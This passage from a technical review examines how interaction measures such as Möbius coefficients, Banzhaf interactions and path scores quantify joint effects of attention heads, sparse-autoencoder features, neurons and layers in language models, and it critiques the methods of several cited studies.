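Butler and colleagues also divided the squared Fourier coefficients of the fitted function into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, particularly those within a layer, made up a markedly larger share in the deeper groups. About a third of the possible pairs in each group (1,488 of 4,560) are within a layer, so these pairs would account for about a third of pair effects if all pairs interacted equally.

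Part of the within-layer share may come from the ablation. After zeroing heads, the researchers multiplied each layer's remaining output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. This compensates for the lost output, but it also amplifies the remaining heads. If a layer has two heads that each add 1, the rescaled output is 2 with both heads, 2 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −2. Without rescaling, it would be 0. The effect is weaker with 32 heads. If their contributions add and about half are present, rescaling turns only about 3% of the variation into interactions. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain a large share by itself, and the threshold in accuracy is a more plausible source. Repeating the experiment with log-odds and without rescaling would test both explanations.

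### Cooperation and competition

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, computed Möbius coefficients from the log-odds of the correct label. They grouped the heads of each layer into eight players, giving 256 coalitions per layer. They ablated a head by making its attention almost uniform. The head then passes on an average over the tokens it can attend to, so it can still convey roughly which words the prompt contains.

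Most coefficients were close to zero, a few were strongly positive and some were negative. Qu and colleagues interpret the negative ones as competition between heads. But a negative coefficient can also mean redundancy, as it can with words. The backup heads, for example, have a negative coefficient even though neither hinders the other.

They also used the coefficients to adjust the model. They exempted the group of heads with the largest coefficient and, in the layer's other heads, reduced attention to tokens that receive an unusually large share of it. Average accuracy on eight text classification datasets rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B improved most on TREC, a question classification dataset, where its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%. Reducing excessive attention may help regardless of which heads are exempt, so these gains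 are evidence that the coefficients are useful only if exempting a random group of the same size works less well.

### Synergy measured from attention patterns

Some games among attention heads are defined without removing heads. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) treats heads as competitors for credit during training and derives their interactions from weights and gradients. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes Möbius coefficients from the entropy of attention patterns instead of the model's output.

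Bouchaffra ran GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and recorded which token each head attended to most at each position. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' patterns, a measure of how varied they are across the 500 problems. For a pair, the dividend is the mutual information,

H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

which is high if one head's pattern predicts the other's. (This is the Möbius coefficient with its sign reversed, and the signs for triples are reversed too.) Every pair had a positive dividend and every triple a negative one, which Bouchaffra takes as evidence that the heads are redundant.

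A simpler explanation for these numbers is that the heads' patterns rarely or never repeat. The entropy of 500 examples cannot exceed ln 500, or about 6.215, and it reaches this limit when every example has a different pattern. If two heads' patterns never repeat, H(A), H(B) and H(A, B) are all at the limit, so the dividend is also 6.215, as it is for almost all pairs in BERT's first layer. The dividend would be the same even if one head's patterns were matched with the other's from different problems.

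GPT-2's first layer fits this explanation as well. Suppose that head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and that every other head, and every combination of heads, is at the limit. The dividend of heads 0, 1 and 2 is then

−[(6.215 + 5.403 + 6.215) − 3 × 6.215 + 6.215] = −5.403,

which matches the published figure. The negative triples therefore probably reflect a sample too small for such detailed patterns. With coarser patterns or far more examples, the dividends could show which heads attend to similar places. They still could not show that the heads do the same job, because two heads can attend to the same token and take different information from it.

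Bouchaffra also scored each head in GPT-2 by its entropy plus half the sum of its pair dividends, then used the scores to prune heads. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random pruning. At rates up to about 12%, random pruning was sometimes better. If the other heads in a layer are at the limit, all 11 of a head's pair dividends equal its own entropy, so its score is 6.5 times that entropy. The result may therefore show only that heads with repetitive attention patterns can be removed with less harm, which would be useful to know but would not be evidence about synergy.

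### Learned features, neurons and layers

A head can do several jobs at once, which makes interactions between heads hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these jobs by rewriting a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used the 16 most active features at one layer and token position as players. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution and left everything else in the vector unchanged.

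They fitted the outputs on 256 random coalitions and tested the fit on another 128. The study covered six tasks, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Adding up single-feature effects left a median of only 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, depending on the task and model. Pair terms improved the ranking of coalitions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues also derive the share of variation that pairs explain,

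Σ B(i, j)² / (16 × variance of v),

where the sum runs over all pairs and B is the Banzhaf interaction.

The interactions are small partly because of the features themselves. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features with random rotations that span the same directions and have the same sum, the unexplained share rose in every combination. It rose from 2.2% to 12.0% for agreement in Mistral, but only from 6.5% to 6.6% for comparing numbers in the same model. A milder intervention, which removed only half of each contribution, also made the effects closer to additive in eight of nine cases.

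Interactions were much larger when the researchers added 16 feature directions at 16 layers of Llama to steer its answers. Single effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy on 1,400 questions unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%. Testing steering directions one at a time would therefore be a poor way to predict their combined effect.

Ma and colleagues found that interactions mostly shrank with depth, the opposite of the results for attention heads. The share that single features could not explain fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 18% to 2% for copying a name in Mistral. The share also fell in eight of nine comparisons with random rotations, so much of the trend probably comes from having fewer nonlinear steps left before the output. Butler and colleagues found more interaction in late layers, but they scored accuracy instead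 of logits and removed about half of the heads in three layers at once. We can't yet say whether interactions generally grow or shrink with depth.

Most of the evidence on individual neurons comes from small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies how features combine at each feed-forward neuron of a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. It uses features from a crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers). According to the paper, nobody had previously applied the standard interaction indices to such features. Its measure takes the feature with the largest input to a neuron and counts the inputs of all the others as interactions. This takes much less computation than the Shapley–Taylor index, and removing features according to either measure had similar effects on the model.

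However, the two measures can give different results. For example, a neuron might output its total input when this is positive and 0 otherwise, with a constant input of 1 and two features that add 2 and 3. The discrete derivative is 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, but the measure that takes less compute still counts the smaller feature as interacting. That measure gives a conservative upper limit on the interaction and can be large even when the features only add.

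Researchers have treated whole layers as players mostly for practical purposes. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to allocate storage across layers when compressing a model to about one bit per weight. An "absent" layer in such a game is a compressed one, so the scores measure the layer's sensitivity to compression rather than what it does.

### Following the path

Interaction scores show that two components have a joint effect but not how that effect travels through the network. Liu and colleagues instead score each path from input to output. They multiply the derivatives along the path, which measure how strongly each unit affects the next, and accumulate the product as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The path scores add up exactly to the change in output, much as Shapley values do.

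Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab, and both inputs can also act through a hidden unit c. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 when either or both inputs are active, as in the backup game, and each input contributes 0.5. If b is 2, the contribution of a is a − ab/2 = 0, even when a is active. The path scores show that a can still have two strong effects, one direct and one through c, that cancel. An interaction score between a and b would show that b changes the effect of a, but not the role of c.

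Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 10²⁸ in one of their 12-layer networks, so they search for the strongest paths instead of listing them all. This search can easily find strong paths that cancel each other out, but it can't easily find an effect spread over many weak paths.

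*Path patching*, an established causal method, can settle the question that the backup example left open. Researchers ablate head A and record head B's output, including any change caused by the layers between them. They then run the model with A intact but replace B's output with the recorded one. B was doing the same work all along if the recorded output is the same as usual, and was compensating for A if the output has changed in a way that raises the score. This takes only a few extra runs per pair, so they could apply it to the strongest cross-layer interactions that ProxySPEX finds. If the two heads are in the same layer, ablating A cannot change B's output, so researchers have to look for the source of the interaction in the feed-forward layers and heads that come after them.
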